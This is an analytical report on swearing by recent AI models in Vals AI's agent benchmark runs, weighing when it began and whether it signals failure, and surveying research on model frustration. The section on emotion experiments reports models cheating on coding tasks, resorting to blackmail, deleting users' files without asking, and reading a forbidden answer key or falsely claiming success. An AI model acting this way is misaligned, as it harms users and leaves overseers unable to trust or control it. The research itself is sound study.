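"Swearing is new", Vals AI concluded from its search. All fourteen models that swore came out on or after 16 July 2026, and the 44 released earlier never swore in 60,949 runs. This is good evidence of a change around that date, but it is weaker than it looks from the number of clean runs, and it goes back only a few months.

### How much the older models wrote

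Vals AI had enough reasoning text from only 21 of the 44 older models, at least 20 million characters each, for an absence of swearing to be informative. It found no swearing from those 21 models in 38,080 runs.

The threshold of 20 million characters is reasonable because swearing is so rare. The newer models wrote 14.6 billion characters and produced all 635 swearing runs that K-News reports, or about one run for every 23 million characters. A model that swore at this average rate would have roughly a 40% chance of never swearing in 20 million characters.

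The 21 older models with more text each wrote over 20 million characters, or at least 420 million in total. At the newer models' average rate, that much text would contain about 18 swearing runs, but that average is high mainly because of the two MiMo models and Inkling 2 Small. The other newer models had about 105 swearing runs, and at their rate the older models should have had at least three. The chance of getting none when three are expected is about 5%.

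This calculation is deliberately biased against the claim that swearing is new. It uses the smallest amount of text the 21 older models could have written. It also excludes the swearing by MiMo and Inkling 2 Small but keeps their text in the total, which understates how often the other newer models swore.

Counting runs instead of characters makes the older models' record look more striking. Among the newer models outside the top three, about one run in 1,240 contained swearing. At that rate, about 31 of the older models' 38,080 runs would have contained it. But this comparison probably overstates the difference, because the older models may have written less per run or spent more of their runs on subjects such as tax and finance, where swearing is rare.

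Both calculations treat runs as independent, but a few models do most of the swearing, so counting models is safer. Vals AI had enough reasoning from 58 models, 21 older and 37 newer. If all fourteen models that swore are among those 58, and release dates made no difference, the chance that none of the 21 older models would have sworn is about one in 1,700.

The calculation allows for the line being drawn at 16 July, the release date of the first model that swore. It is based on how many clean models came before the first one that swore, whenever that one was released.

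A bigger problem is that several of the fourteen models are closely related. For example, four are versions of DeepSeek, and Fireworks made Ember-1 from Kimi K3. Counting each family once reduces the fourteen to eight and raises the chance to about one in 100. It would be higher still if the clean models were grouped the same way. Luck is still an unlikely explanation, but much less unlikely than it seems from the run counts.

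The older group also covers a short period. Vals AI's chart of the models with enough reasoning begins in February 2026, so "new" here means new since the first half of 2026. The comparison doesn't show how often models swore in 2025 or earlier.

### The share of models that swear

Swearing is more common among recent models than "fourteen of 102" suggests, because the 102 include the 44 older models and many that showed little of their reasoning.

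| Models counted | Number | Share that swore |
|---|---|---|
| All models searched | 102 | 14% |
| Released on or after 16 July | 58 | 24% |
| Released on or after 16 July, with enough reasoning to read | 37 | up to 38% |

The 58 models in the second row are not the 58 with enough reasoning. The two numbers just happen to match.

The 38% figure assumes that all fourteen models that swore are among the 37. This is almost certainly true of the five that swore most. Kimi K3 made 3,771 runs, so it needed an average of about 5,300 characters of reasoning per run, or two to three pages, to reach 20 million characters. Ember-1 needed about 12,000 per run, which is still little for an agent that may work for hundreds of steps.

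The other nine are less certain. Gemini 3.6 Flash is the least certain, because it is a closed model and Google may have returned only summaries of its reasoning. If three of the nine fell short of the threshold, the share would be 30%. If all nine did, it would be 14%, the same as for the full 102.

Even at a rate of 38%, most of the newer models never swore (at least 23 of the 37 with enough reasoning). A release date after mid-July is therefore a poor predictor of whether a particular model will swear. The models that do swear also differ greatly in how often.

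### MiMo V2.5 Pro and V2.6 Pro

The older and newer groups contain models from different developers, and the runs may be on different tasks. Comparing two versions from the same developer on the same benchmark avoids much of this problem. The best such pair is MiMo V2.5 Pro, released in April, and MiMo V2.6 Pro, released in September.

Vals AI found no swearing in any of V2.5 Pro's 198 runs on Terminal-Bench 4 or 140 runs on Code Migration. For V2.6 Pro, it found swearing in 19 of 198 runs on Terminal-Bench 4 and 42 of 260 on Code Migration.

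If every run were independent and the two versions were equally likely to swear, chance would almost never produce the first of these splits. Each of the 19 swearing runs would be about as likely to come from one version as from the other, so the chance that all 19 would come from V2.6 Pro is about one in 2¹⁹, or one in 520,000. The exact figure is nearer one in 800,000, because each V2.6 Pro run that swears leaves one fewer to account for the rest.

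The runs are not independent, though, because agents attempt the same tasks repeatedly. Each model probably attempted 66 tasks three times, since 198 is three times 66 and Vals AI labels one of Inkling 2 Small's runs on this benchmark "run 3". If a task leads a model to swear on one attempt, the model is likely to swear on the next attempt too.

In the most extreme case, V2.6 Pro's 19 swearing runs could have come from only seven tasks. That would be like seven coin tosses instead of 19, and the chance of all seven going the same way is one in 128. The real chance is between one in 128 and one in 800,000, depending on how many tasks the swearing came from.

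The same result on Code Migration, a separate set of tasks, makes luck much less plausible. At V2.6 Pro's rate, V2.5 Pro would have sworn in about 23 of its 140 runs. If the runs were independent, the chance of a split this extreme would be about one in 250 million. Here too, repeated tasks make that figure less reliable. V2.6 Pro also made nearly twice as many runs, so the two versions may not have attempted quite the same mix of tasks.

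Part of the gap could exist because V2.5 Pro wrote less text, but the difference in length would have to be large. If both versions swore equally often per page, V2.5 Pro would have had to write only about a sixth as much as the other version on Terminal-Bench 4 to have even a 5% chance of not swearing at all.

Language is harder to rule out as an explanation. If V2.5 Pro reasoned in Chinese more often than V2.6 Pro, the English word list could have missed swearing by the older version. Counting the Chinese characters in both models' reasoning would show whether this is a serious problem.

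Xiaomi's model wrote English swear words far more often in September than in April on the same kinds of task. Unless language explains the gap, something else changed between those months to cause it.

### The Inkling models

Thinking Machines' earlier models, Inkling and Inkling Small, never swore either, while Inkling 2 Small swore in 4.8% of its runs. A model that swore at that rate would have less than a 5% chance of completing even 61 runs without swearing.

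This comparison is less convincing than the MiMo one because the conditions may have been different. Inkling Small wrote only about a quarter as much per task in Artificial Analysis' tests. If swearing rose in proportion to the amount of text, its expected rate would be about 1.2%, and an equally surprising result would require around 250 runs without swearing.

The choice of benchmarks could matter even more. Vals AI found "fuck" in 46 of Inkling 2 Small's 790 runs (5.8%) on the five benchmarks with the longest runs, but in four of 1,865 (0.2%) on the other eight. An older Inkling model tested mostly on those eight could seem to swear rarely even if it were just as prone to swearing. The MiMo comparison avoids this problem because it gives separate results for each benchmark.

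### Kimi K3 and Ember-1

Comparing Kimi K3 with Ember-1 can help show whether further training can make the same model swear more. It can't show whether swearing began in July, because both are newer models. Ember-1 swore in 31 of 1,676 runs (1.8%) and K3 in 19 of 3,771 (0.5%). If the runs were independent and the tasks comparable, Ember-1's rate would exceed K3's by this much by chance about one time in 200,000.

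But the two models may well have attempted different mixes of tasks, since K3 made more than twice as many runs. Suppose each model made 790 of its runs on the five long-run benchmarks, as Inkling 2 Small did, and swore only on those. Ember-1's rate on the long benchmarks would then be 3.9% and K3's 2.4%. K3's overall rate would be lower mostly because it made about 2,100 more runs than Ember-1 on the other benchmarks.

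In that case, the gap would shrink from nearly four times to 1.6 times, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in 17. The real mixes could be more or less alike than in this example. It would be much better to compare the two models' rates on Terminal-Bench 4 alone, where both swore.

If the gap is real, longer reasoning probably doesn't explain it, because Fireworks trained Ember-1 to use fewer reasoning tokens than K3. If Ember-1 did write less in these runs, the ratio of its swearing to K3's was even higher per page than per run.

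Closely related models can also differ with no obvious trend over time. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash swore in 0.4% of its runs, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 swore in 0.06%. The suffix looks like a date, 17 October, but the names don't show which version is newer. If the one without the suffix came first, the model swore less after an update.

### Swearing outside the Vals AI runs

AI systems swore long before July 2026. According to Wilton, IBM research scientist Eric Brown fed the Urban Dictionary, a collection of slang definitions, into the company's Watson computer in 2011. Brown wanted Watson to understand informal expressions such as "OMG" and "hot mess", but it also began using "bullshit" in its answers. The team quickly added filters to remove the profanity.

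Watson's case doesn't contradict Vals AI's finding, which is about recent models working as agents. The cause of Watson's swearing was also unusually clear, since Brown had just given the system many swear words.

Later chatbots could swear in some contexts. Desmarais (2026) describes in Euronews a Journal of Pragmatics study in which researchers gave messages from five escalating human disputes to ChatGPT 4.0 and asked it for the most plausible reply. As the arguments became more heated, the model produced insults and profanity. A plausible reply to an abusive message is often abusive, so in a sense the model was doing what the researchers had asked.

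The LessWrong post *Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code* describes informal attempts to get ChatGPT, Claude and Llama 3.1 to swear. None of them would without a direct request, even when asked to imitate someone like a sailor. This fits with swearing being uncommon in older models, but a few attempts can't rule out a rate of one in a thousand, and the post covers replies rather than long stretches of reasoning.

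Claude's outburst in the December 2025 bug report is the closest case to the ones Vals AI found. Claude swore during difficult technical work, without any hostile language from the user. This happened seven months before K3 came out, so it contradicts the broad claim that models never did this before July 2026, but it is consistent with the absence of swearing in the 21 older models, the earliest of which came out in February 2026.

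One report also can't show how common such outbursts were. TechSpot writes that swearing "used to be an occasional glitch in isolated cases" and now appears "measurably more often", but there is no measured rate for 2025 to compare against. If a model had sworn in one in 2,000 runs that year, almost nobody would have noticed without reading the reasoning in bulk.

A separate wave of reports in August 2026 described ChatGPT swearing in chats with ordinary users. In TechRadar's *ChatGPT has started dropping unexpected f-bombs*, Graham Barlow describes a chat about an anime series in which ChatGPT used the f-word to condemn a character's actions. Barlow had written "God damn" earlier, but ChatGPT was the first to use the f-word. His colleagues and users on Reddit had noticed the same change.

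Jordan News' *ChatGPT uses profanity more frequently as users notice sudden shift*, which relays reporting by Business Insider, gives other examples, including a recipe in which ChatGPT used an expletive to describe an amount of sliced green onions. It adds that ChatGPT had occasionally sworn before, so users were reporting an increase. Their experiences varied, and one user, who thought ChatGPT was copying the swearing in her own messages, found that its swearing seemed to taper off.

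Barlow's explanation is similar. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, tells them to avoid swearing by default, but the context of a conversation can override this. For example, a request to talk like a realistic pirate would override it, and an informal chat with some mild swearing might too.

That could explain why ChatGPT swore at some users and not others, but it doesn't explain why the reports began in August. A change of model fits the timing better. Jordan News says the surge roughly coincided with the move from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Luna as the default for free users, which OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) dates to 6 August. OpenAI declined to comment on the swearing. Nobody has published a count, though, and some of the apparent surge could come from users watching for swearing after reading about it.

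The swearing that users noticed in GPT-5.6 probably came from models released after 16 July, which would fit the July line. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reported the broad release of GPT-5.6 on 9 July, a week before K3. But OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a document about the August update, distinguishes the July versions from new ones that went into ChatGPT's ordinary chats on 6 August. The July versions remained in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and in ChatGPT Work.

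None of the fourteen models that swore in Vals AI's search is from OpenAI. This could still be consistent with the user reports, since a model might swear in a casual chat about television but not while repairing software, or the reverse. Of the models that wrote "fuck" in Vals AI's graded runs, only Inkling 2 Small did so in a message to the user.

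## Whether swearing signals failure

Runs in which a model wrote "fuck" failed more often than runs in general. Much of the difference probably comes from the tasks, because the models wrote the word mostly on benchmarks where they usually fail. The word is also a poor warning sign, since almost no failed runs contain it.

The comparison covers 81 graded runs with "fuck" or a variant:

| Model | Graded runs with "fuck" | Failed | Failure rate | Failure rate for comparison |
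|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling 2 Small | 48 | 46 | 96% | about 75% |
| Five other models | 33 | 29 | 88% | 61% |

According to Vals AI, 75% of all Inkling 2 Small's graded runs failed. If each of the 48 runs had a 25% chance of passing, two or fewer would pass about one time in 7,000. For the other models, if each of the 33 runs had a 39% chance of passing, four or fewer would pass about one time in 1,400. Some runs repeat the same task, so the true odds are less extreme, but luck alone is still a poor explanation for either gap.

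### The 12% and 39% success rates

The most widely quoted version of this result comes from TechSpot, which reports a success rate of 12% for runs with profanity and 39% "across all runs". The ExtremeTech passage that LampLighter copied gives the equivalent failure rates, 88% and 61%, but applies the 61% to cases where the models "didn't swear".

TechSpot's version is more likely to be right, because Vals AI compared Inkling 2 Small with all its graded runs in the first post. The difference hardly matters, though. Four of the five other models made about 11,700 runs in total. If 61% of those failed, leaving out the 33 runs with "fuck" would only lower the rate to 60.9%.

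The set of models covered by the 61% matters much more, and neither account specifies it. MiMo V2.6 Pro produced 27 of the 36 runs in which a model other than Inkling 2 Small wrote "fuck". The fairest comparison would be with MiMo's own failure rate on the same benchmarks, because an average over all 102 models would include many that are much weaker or stronger.

The 12% matches four passes in 33 runs, which is 12.1%. With so few runs, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 3% to 28%. One more pass would have raised the figure to 15%.

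TechSpot's phrase "runs with profanity" is also too broad for these 33 runs, which exclude Inkling 2 Small and every run whose strongest swearing was "wtf" or "shit". Adding Inkling 2 Small gives six passes in 81 runs, or 7%. Runs with only the milder swearing make up 549 of the 635 swearing runs and could have a quite different success rate.

### Swearing as a warning sign

For Inkling 2 Small, the odds of failure are about 3 to 1 for all graded runs and 23 to 1 for runs with "fuck". The second figure is uncertain because only two of those runs passed. Its 95% margin of error includes odds as low as 6 to 1, which would still be double the odds for all graded runs.

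But Vals AI also reports that 96% of the model's failed runs never swore. In 1,000 typical graded runs, the results would look roughly like this:

| | Failed | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with "fuck" | 30 | 1 | 31 |
| Runs without it | 720 | 249 | 969 |
| Total | 750 | 250 | 1,000 |

A user who treated the word as a sign of failure would be right 30 times out of 31 but would miss 720 failures. The user could infer almost nothing from the word's absence, because 74% of the runs without it also fail.

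Predicting failure for every run with "fuck" and success for every other run would be correct for 279 of the 1,000 runs, compared with 750 for predicting failure every time.

The word is even rarer in the other models' failures. If the 61% failure rate applies to the four models with known run counts, they had roughly 7,100 failed runs, and at most 29 of those contained "fuck". Flagging runs that contain the word would miss more than 99% of their failures.

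Across the 81 graded runs, stopping at the first "fuck" would have cut off six that went on to succeed. It would also save little computing for Inkling 2 Small, which usually writes the word late in a run.

This is why Vals AI can write that Inkling 2 Small's swearing "doesn't predict failure" while TechSpot's headline says that swearing usually means a model is failing. TechSpot looks only at the runs with swearing, nearly all of which failed. Vals AI points out that most runs fail anyway and that few failed runs contain swearing. Frank's later remark, "Swearing runs usually fail", is true, but Inkling 2 Small's other runs usually fail too.

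Vals AI's wording is too strong for the raw numbers. A rise in the odds from 3:1 to 23:1 makes the word a predictor in the ordinary statistical sense, even if it applies to few runs. It is harder to say whether the word still predicts anything once the task is known.

The 96% figure doesn't quite fit the rest of the data. If nearly all 2,655 runs had a grade, about 1,990 of them would have failed. The 46 failed runs with "fuck" would be 2.3% of those, so 98% of failed runs would not contain the word.

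The most likely explanation is that only about 1,500 runs have a grade, perhaps because some benchmarks give partial marks instead of a pass or fail. If so, the table above is about right.

"Never swore" could also refer to the longer list of swear words. In that case, about 80 of the roughly 127 runs with any swearing would have failed. That failure rate of roughly 63% is lower than the model's average, so the milder swearing wouldn't be a sign of failure. This reading is less likely, because the first post otherwise uses "swearing" to mean "fuck" when it gives results.

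### Hard tasks

Swearing can be correlated with failure even if it has nothing to do with how a particular attempt turns out. Suppose a model fails 95% of 1,000 runs on a hard benchmark and 55% of 1,000 runs on an easier one, for an overall failure rate of 75%. It swears in 50 of the hard runs and two of the easy ones, and on each benchmark the runs with swearing fail as often as the rest. About 93% of the 52 runs with swearing would fail, because most of them were on the hard benchmark.

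Inkling 2 Small's results closely resemble this invented example. Thinking Machines reports a score of 81.6% on Vibe Code Bench, where the model never wrote "fuck" in 50 runs, and 5.7% on Terminal-Bench Science, where it wrote the word relatively often.

The 50 runs with "fuck" were mostly on difficult benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Runs with "fuck" | Inkling 2 Small's score |
|---|---|---|
| ProgramBench | 20 | no published figure found |
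| SRE Bench | 10 | no published figure found |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 9 | 13% |
| Terminal-Bench Science | 5 | 5.7% |
| Four others | 6 | not used here |

The 13% comes from Artificial Analysis. At these scores, 14 typical runs on the two Terminal-Bench benchmarks would include only one or two passes. All 14 runs with "fuck" would fail by chance about one time in five, so it would be unremarkable if they did.

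ProgramBench matters most because it has the most runs. Yang and colleagues found that no submission by nine earlier models passed every hidden test, so Inkling 2 Small could plausibly have a pass rate near zero if Vals AI requires a perfect result. But newer models may do better, and Vals AI may accept less than a perfect result.

Vals AI's SRE Bench is private, and its subject is uncertain. DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, has a benchmark called SRE-Bench that tests software reverse engineering, or working out what a program does without its source code. It uses 19 private programs that experts wrote for the purpose. But SRE also commonly stands for "site reliability engineering", the work of keeping online services running. Vals AI's benchmark could be about that instead, in which case a score on one benchmark would not predict a score on the other.

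Since these two scores are missing, the best option is to try several values. If Inkling 2 Small passes almost nothing on ProgramBench, it must pass about 30% of its runs outside ProgramBench and the two Terminal-Bench benchmarks to reach 25% overall. Its pass rate on SRE Bench could be lower than that, so the last row of the next table assumes 10%. Each row gives the number of failures to expect among the 48 graded runs if swearing made no difference.

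| Assumed pass rate on ProgramBench | Assumed pass rate on SRE Bench and the four others | Expected failures out of 48 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 40 |
| 0% | 30% | 42 |
| 0% | 10% | 45 |

Without any adjustment for the tasks, the expected number of failures is 36. The actual number was 46, and the choice of benchmarks accounts for between four and nine of the ten extra failures under these assumptions. A result at least as bad as the real one would happen by chance about two times in five in the last row and about one time in 25 in the middle row.

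These estimates are rough because Artificial Analysis and Thinking Machines ran their own tests, possibly with different settings from Vals AI's, and because the calculation treats all the tasks within a benchmark as equally hard. If Inkling 2 Small swears mostly on the hardest tasks in each benchmark, differences in difficulty would explain even more of the gap.

The same adjustment shrinks the gap for the other models. MiMo V2.6 Pro wrote "fuck" in 13 ProgramBench runs. If all 13 were graded and that model also passes almost nothing there, those failures are not evidence that swearing signals failure. That would leave 20 graded runs, of which four passed, compared with about eight expected at a 39% pass rate. Chance alone would produce a result this low about one time in 16, compared with one in 1,400 before the adjustment. Some of the 20 were on Terminal-Bench 4, which is also hard, so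 the true gap may be even smaller.

There is no good evidence yet that a model is more likely to fail a task when it swears than when it attempts the same task without swearing. It would be surprising if there were no link, because MiMo V2.6 Pro usually writes "fuck" right after a failed check, and a run with many failed checks is probably going badly. But anyone watching the run can see the failed checks directly, so the swearing would be useful only if it revealed something that the test results did not.

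### The comparison with people

TechSpot writes that studies, which it doesn't name, have found that swearing can help people push through hard problems. It writes that the Vals AI results show no sign of such a benefit for AI.

The human evidence is mostly about the narrower question of whether swearing helps people tolerate pain. Cleveland Clinic's *Is Cursing a Sign of Intelligence?* mentions studies that link profanity to pain relief, and asks whether such associations are real. In a typical experiment, volunteers hold a hand in ice-cold water while repeating either a swear word or a neutral word, and they tend to last longer with the swear word. This is a kind of persistence, but the task is very different from finding a bug.

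The experiments also differ from the Vals AI data in that the researchers decide when people swear. The same volunteer can do the test once with a swear word and once without, so the difference can't arise because people swear only when the water is coldest. Nobody told the models when to swear. If they tend to swear when they are stuck, comparing runs with and without swearing mostly compares runs that got stuck with runs that went smoothly.

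Swearing could help a model even if the model nearly always fails after swearing. Suppose Inkling 2 Small passes 2% of the runs in which it gets badly stuck and doesn't swear, and 4% of equally stuck runs in which it does. Swearing would then double its chance of success, but the swearing runs would still pass far less often than the model's average of 25%. Their pass rate would also match the two in 48 that Vals AI found. The data are just as consistent with swearing halving the chance of success, which would be the case if equally stuck runs without swearing passed 8% of the time.

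TechSpot is therefore right that the results show no benefit from swearing, but they couldn't have shown one. They also don't show any harm.

### Comparisons that would settle it

Vals AI could learn more from the runs it already has. On ProgramBench, MiMo V2.6 Pro swore in 133 runs and didn't swear in 65, a much more even split than on any other benchmark with published figures for this model. Passes may be too rare there to be useful, but the share of hidden tests each submission passes would show smaller differences. Other models' results on the same program would show how hard it is. If MiMo scored equally well on equally hard programs whether or not it swore, knowing that it swore wouldn't improve a prediction based on the program's difficulty.

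The models probably attempted each Terminal-Bench 4 task three times, so Vals AI could compare attempts at the same task. Only tasks with mixed results would help, because if a model fails all three attempts, the result is the same whether or not it swore.

Neither comparison would show what effect the swearing has, because that requires changing the swearing and keeping everything else the same. This is easier with a model than with a person, because a researcher can restart a run from the same saved point repeatedly.

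For example, Ember-1 wrote "FUCK. solvefail AGAIN." after a failed check on the data-recovery task. A researcher could save the text and files at that step, make one copy with the first word and one without it, and let the model continue many times from each. Since both copies would be equally stuck, any difference in how often the continuations passed would come from the word. The method requires control over the reasoning text, so it is most practical with an open-weight model.

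To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the pass rate from 4% to 8%, the researcher would need about 550 continuations of each kind, ideally from many different runs. Using partial scores could reduce that number. Deleting a single word might have little effect if the surrounding text is still in capitals and full of exclamation marks, so a fuller test would include a third version that describes the failed check calmly.

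## Experiments on distress and profanity in models

Vals AI only observed its runs, so its counts can't show what makes a model swear. In experiments on other models, researchers have changed how a user responds to the model, the activity inside it, the conversation it continues, or the text it learns from. Most of these experiments measured distressed or impolite language rather than swearing. None tested MiMo V2.6 or Inkling 2 Small.

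### Rejecting a model's answers

In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) gave nine models tasks and repeatedly told them that their answers were wrong. Many of the tasks were impossible number puzzles. In one, the model had to make 156 from 4, 6, 25 and 100 without producing 150 along the way, and was falsely told that a solution existed. Others were ordinary requests or simple questions, such as what the capital of France is. Most rejections were neutral in tone.

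A grading model, Claude Sonnet 4, picked out the most negative passage in each reply and scored it from 0 (no negative emotion) to 10 (something like a breakdown). The researchers counted 5 or more as high frustration.

Google's Gemma 3 27B reached high frustration in more than 70% of the puzzle conversations with seven rejections. According to Platformer's *The scientific case for being nice to your chatbot*, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did so more than 20% of the time. The models from other developers, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, stayed below 1%.

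Gemma's average score rose from 1.5 on its first reply to 5.5 on its eighth. To find out why, the researchers changed one part of the conversation at a time:

| Version of the puzzle conversation | Gemma replies with high frustration |
|---|---|
| Repeated rejections, earlier replies visible | over 70% by the eighth turn |
| The same history pasted into one long message | 77% by the eighth turn |
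| Rejections, but earlier replies hidden | about 14% by the fifth turn |
| "Continue" or "Okay" instead of rejections | almost none |

So both the rejections and the model's own earlier replies mattered. The last row doesn't quite show that being stuck is harmless, because a model that receives only "Okay" after a wrong answer may not detect that it is stuck.

Gemma's tendency seems to come mostly from the later stages of its training. A base model has learned to predict text but not yet to act as an assistant. Soligo and colleagues had base and finished versions of Gemma, Qwen and OLMo continue the same partly written replies. The three base models were broadly similar. When the opening was neutral, the finished Gemma introduced high frustration in 6% of its continuations, compared with 2% for its base model and none for the finished Qwen and OLMo. The researchers had no access to Google's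 training process, so they could not say which part was responsible.

However, they could reverse the effect with direct preference optimisation, which shows a model pairs of replies and adjusts it towards the preferred one. They used only 280 pairs, each containing a calm and a frustrated reply to a number puzzle. The share of high-frustration replies across all the tests fell from 35% to 0.3%, and scores on mathematics, science and reasoning tests did not drop.

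Training Gemma to imitate 650 calm replies did not work, and a variant with the tone of an enthusiastic teacher made matters slightly worse. That variant also wrote much longer replies, averaging 1,074 words instead of 447 on one set of puzzles, which gave it more chances to write something emotional. Even after retraining with the successful method, 38% of the model's continuations were still highly frustrated when the researchers started it in the middle of a breakdown.

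The scores measure wording, which the grader judged imperfectly. It gave a 0 to one reply that includes the words "I feel terrible", and the researchers used that reply as an example of calm. A second grading model came within one point of the first on 78% of a sample of 260 replies. This agreement is enough to establish a gap between 70% and 1%, but small differences between models mean little.

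### Changing emotion patterns inside a model

Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic searched the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 for patterns that correspond to emotions. Activations are the lists of numbers a model produces at each layer as it processes text. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) describes the method. Claude wrote short stories on 100 topics, each about a character feeling one of 171 emotions, and the researchers instructed it never to name the emotion. For each emotion, they averaged the activations over its stories and subtracted the average for the other emotions. They then removed patterns that were also common in neutral dialogue. The result was an emotion vector, a direction in the activations that corresponds to an emotion such as fear.

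Researchers can measure how strongly a vector like this is present at any point in a text. They can also add it to the model's activations, which is called steering, and see what the model does differently.

In some cases, the measurements followed the situation rather than the user's tone. Platformer describes a test in which a user casually mentions taking a dangerous dose of Tylenol. The fear vector was stronger when the researchers wrote a larger dose into the same message. In an impossible coding task, the desperation vector grew stronger as the code failed its tests. The coding task is the closest parallel to the Vals AI runs in these studies, because the bad news came from a test result rather than from an unhappy user.

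Steering Claude toward desperation also made it cheat more on coding tasks, and steering it toward calm made it cheat less. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) reports that adding desperation raised cheating from 5% to 70% and, in a separate test, raised the share of runs in which Claude resorted to blackmail from 22% to 72%.

Unpleasant emotions don't always produce worse behaviour, though. An early version of a later model, Claude Mythos, sometimes deleted users' files without asking. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic told Platformer that steering it with positive emotions made this more likely, while negative ones made it more likely to stop and think. Lindsey also said people might take the Sonnet paper as proof that models are conscious or have feelings, but "we really haven't shown that."

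Barenholtz raises a different objection, that finding an emotion vector may be easier than it sounds. Stories about grief share a lot of vocabulary even if none of them contains the word "grief". Barenholtz took stories about 12 emotions, which another researcher had generated with the same instructions, and averaged the usual associations of each story's words, ignoring word order. This crude method, with no language model reading the stories, identified the right emotion 41% to 51% of the time, compared with about 8% for random guessing.

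This weakens the argument that a model must have a concept of grief because researchers can detect grief in its activations. It doesn't explain the steering results, which Barenholtz's method can't test, and it doesn't easily explain the Tylenol result, since almost nothing in the message changed except a number.

Steering is also artificial, and the state it produces may be much stronger than any that arises during normal use. Jhaveri and colleagues therefore tested whether rejection alone would change behaviour. They gave Gemma 3 27B either seven rejections or seven neutral replies, and then a chance to misbehave, for example by claiming to have solved an impossible puzzle or by opening an answer key it had been told not to read. The model misbehaved 65% of the time after rejections and 49% of the time after neutral replies. Almost all the increase came from reading the answer key.

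It is less clear whether frustration caused that increase. When the researchers steered Gemma towards desperation, misbehaviour fell by 4 percentage points, and steering it in a random direction had almost the same effect. They steered it only slightly, so this is weak evidence against a causal role. But the large effects that Anthropic found in Claude haven't been reproduced in Gemma.

### Continuing an argument

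In the Lancaster University experiment, ChatGPT produced insults without being given a difficult task. Tantucci and Culpeper (2026), in *Can ChatGPT reciprocate impoliteness?*, used five filmed disputes over parking spaces. At each turn, they gave ChatGPT the conversation so far and asked for "the most plausible response" by a particular speaker. They then compared its response with what that person had said.

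Each turn scored two points for every conventional insult or threat, one for every rude word and one for addressing the other person as "you", plus an adjustment for length. Before that adjustment, "you fucking idiot" scores 5.

ChatGPT was more restrained than the people, whose turns scored about half a point higher for rudeness on average. It used fewer swear words and relied more on sarcasm and other indirect rudeness, which appeared in 27% of its turns and 9% of theirs. But its replies became ruder as the disputes went on, by about 0.08 points a turn. Later, it wrote lines such as "you speccy little gobshite" and threatened to scratch someone's car.

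Tantucci and Culpeper conclude that a long hostile conversation can override the model's training to be polite. Lancaster University's *AI can give as good as it gets ... or better* makes the stronger claim that AI systems can learn "to seek revenge", which the experiment doesn't support. ChatGPT was supplying lines for the people in the dispute, so the insults weren't aimed at it.

The experiment also can't separate the effect of a conversation's length from that of its hostility. ChatGPT always saw the real human turns, which tend to get ruder as a dispute goes on, so its replies could have become ruder only because the latest turn was ruder. Calm conversations of the same length would have been a useful comparison. Desmarais reports in *ChatGPT mirrors abusive language in heated conversations, study finds* that OpenAI responded that the model was GPT-4o, which is no longer available.

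### Training a model on profanity

*Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code* examines what else changes when a model learns to swear. Researchers had previously trained models to write insecure code and found that the models also gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Swearing is a useful comparison because it breaks the norm that assistants are polite without being harmful in itself.

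The experimenter collected a model's factual answers about topics from Wikipedia and had another model rewrite them with frequent swearing but the same facts. Two models then checked the rewrites and rejected any that were hostile or inaccurate. The experimenter trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, on the about 2,000 rewrites that passed, and trained a second on the clean original answers.

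The first copy swore freely on questions that had nothing to do with Wikipedia. It was also less coherent, and an automatic grader rated many of its answers as badly misaligned. The swearing itself accounted for much of the poor rating. For example, the grader gave 10 out of 100 to a profane but harmless description of a seed vault. Some bias remained after the experimenter told the grader to ignore profanity and switched to a different grading model.

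The experimenter then read the 75 answers with the worst ratings and judged only ten clearly malicious and two merely selfish. Most of the others sounded like a gruff, opinionated person who swears a lot but is usually harmless. The copy trained on clean answers produced no malicious ones.

One person did nearly all of this rating, on one small model, so the figure of ten is rough. The change in style is much harder to doubt. A couple of thousand examples were enough to make a polite model swear in answers to unrelated questions.

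### What carries over to the Vals AI runs

The rejection experiments fit one Vals AI finding, that MiMo V2.6 Pro usually wrote "fuck" right after a failed check. An agent learns from a failed check that its answer is wrong, much as it does from the message "Still wrong. Think harder." Anthropic's coding example suggests that a test result can have the same effect as a user's rejection.

Gemma expressed distress mostly by apologising and criticising itself, while the swearing in the Vals AI excerpts is mostly about the problem. Soligo and colleagues also switched off the models' reasoning where they could, so they mainly scored messages to a user. In Vals AI's graded runs, every model that wrote "fuck" except Inkling 2 Small did so only in its reasoning. People often swear in private and apologise in public, and models that learned from human text could do the same, but nobody has tested this.

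A gradual build-up like Gemma's would also fit Inkling 2 Small better than MiMo V2.6 Pro, because Inkling wrote the word mostly late in its runs, while MiMo wrote it mostly early.

The parking disputes are not a close match for the Vals AI runs, where the agents weren't arguing with anyone. But a model also continues its own text, so one outburst can make another more likely, as in Inkling 2 Small's runaway loops. Gemma expressed less frustration when its earlier replies were hidden, which is consistent with this.

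The profanity experiment shows that a fairly small amount of training text can make a model swear, but not that either company used such text. It is also a reason not to treat swearing as a sign that a model is malicious, since most of the worst-rated answers were not malicious.

### Two meanings of "frustrated"

When people call a model frustrated, they could mean that it is in a functional state, a condition inside the model that arises when things go badly and changes what it does next. A model in this state might cheat or give up more readily, whether or not it swears. People could also mean only that the model is following a writing convention, in which words like "FUCK" usually come after repeated failure.

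Even on the second reading, a model needs some internal record that the situation calls for angry text in order to predict it. The question is whether that record affects anything besides the wording.

Soligo and colleagues found signs of negative emotion in Gemma's activations 20 to 40 tokens before the first emotional words. This shows that the emotion isn't just added at the last moment, but the early signs might well come from the model preparing to write something despairing.

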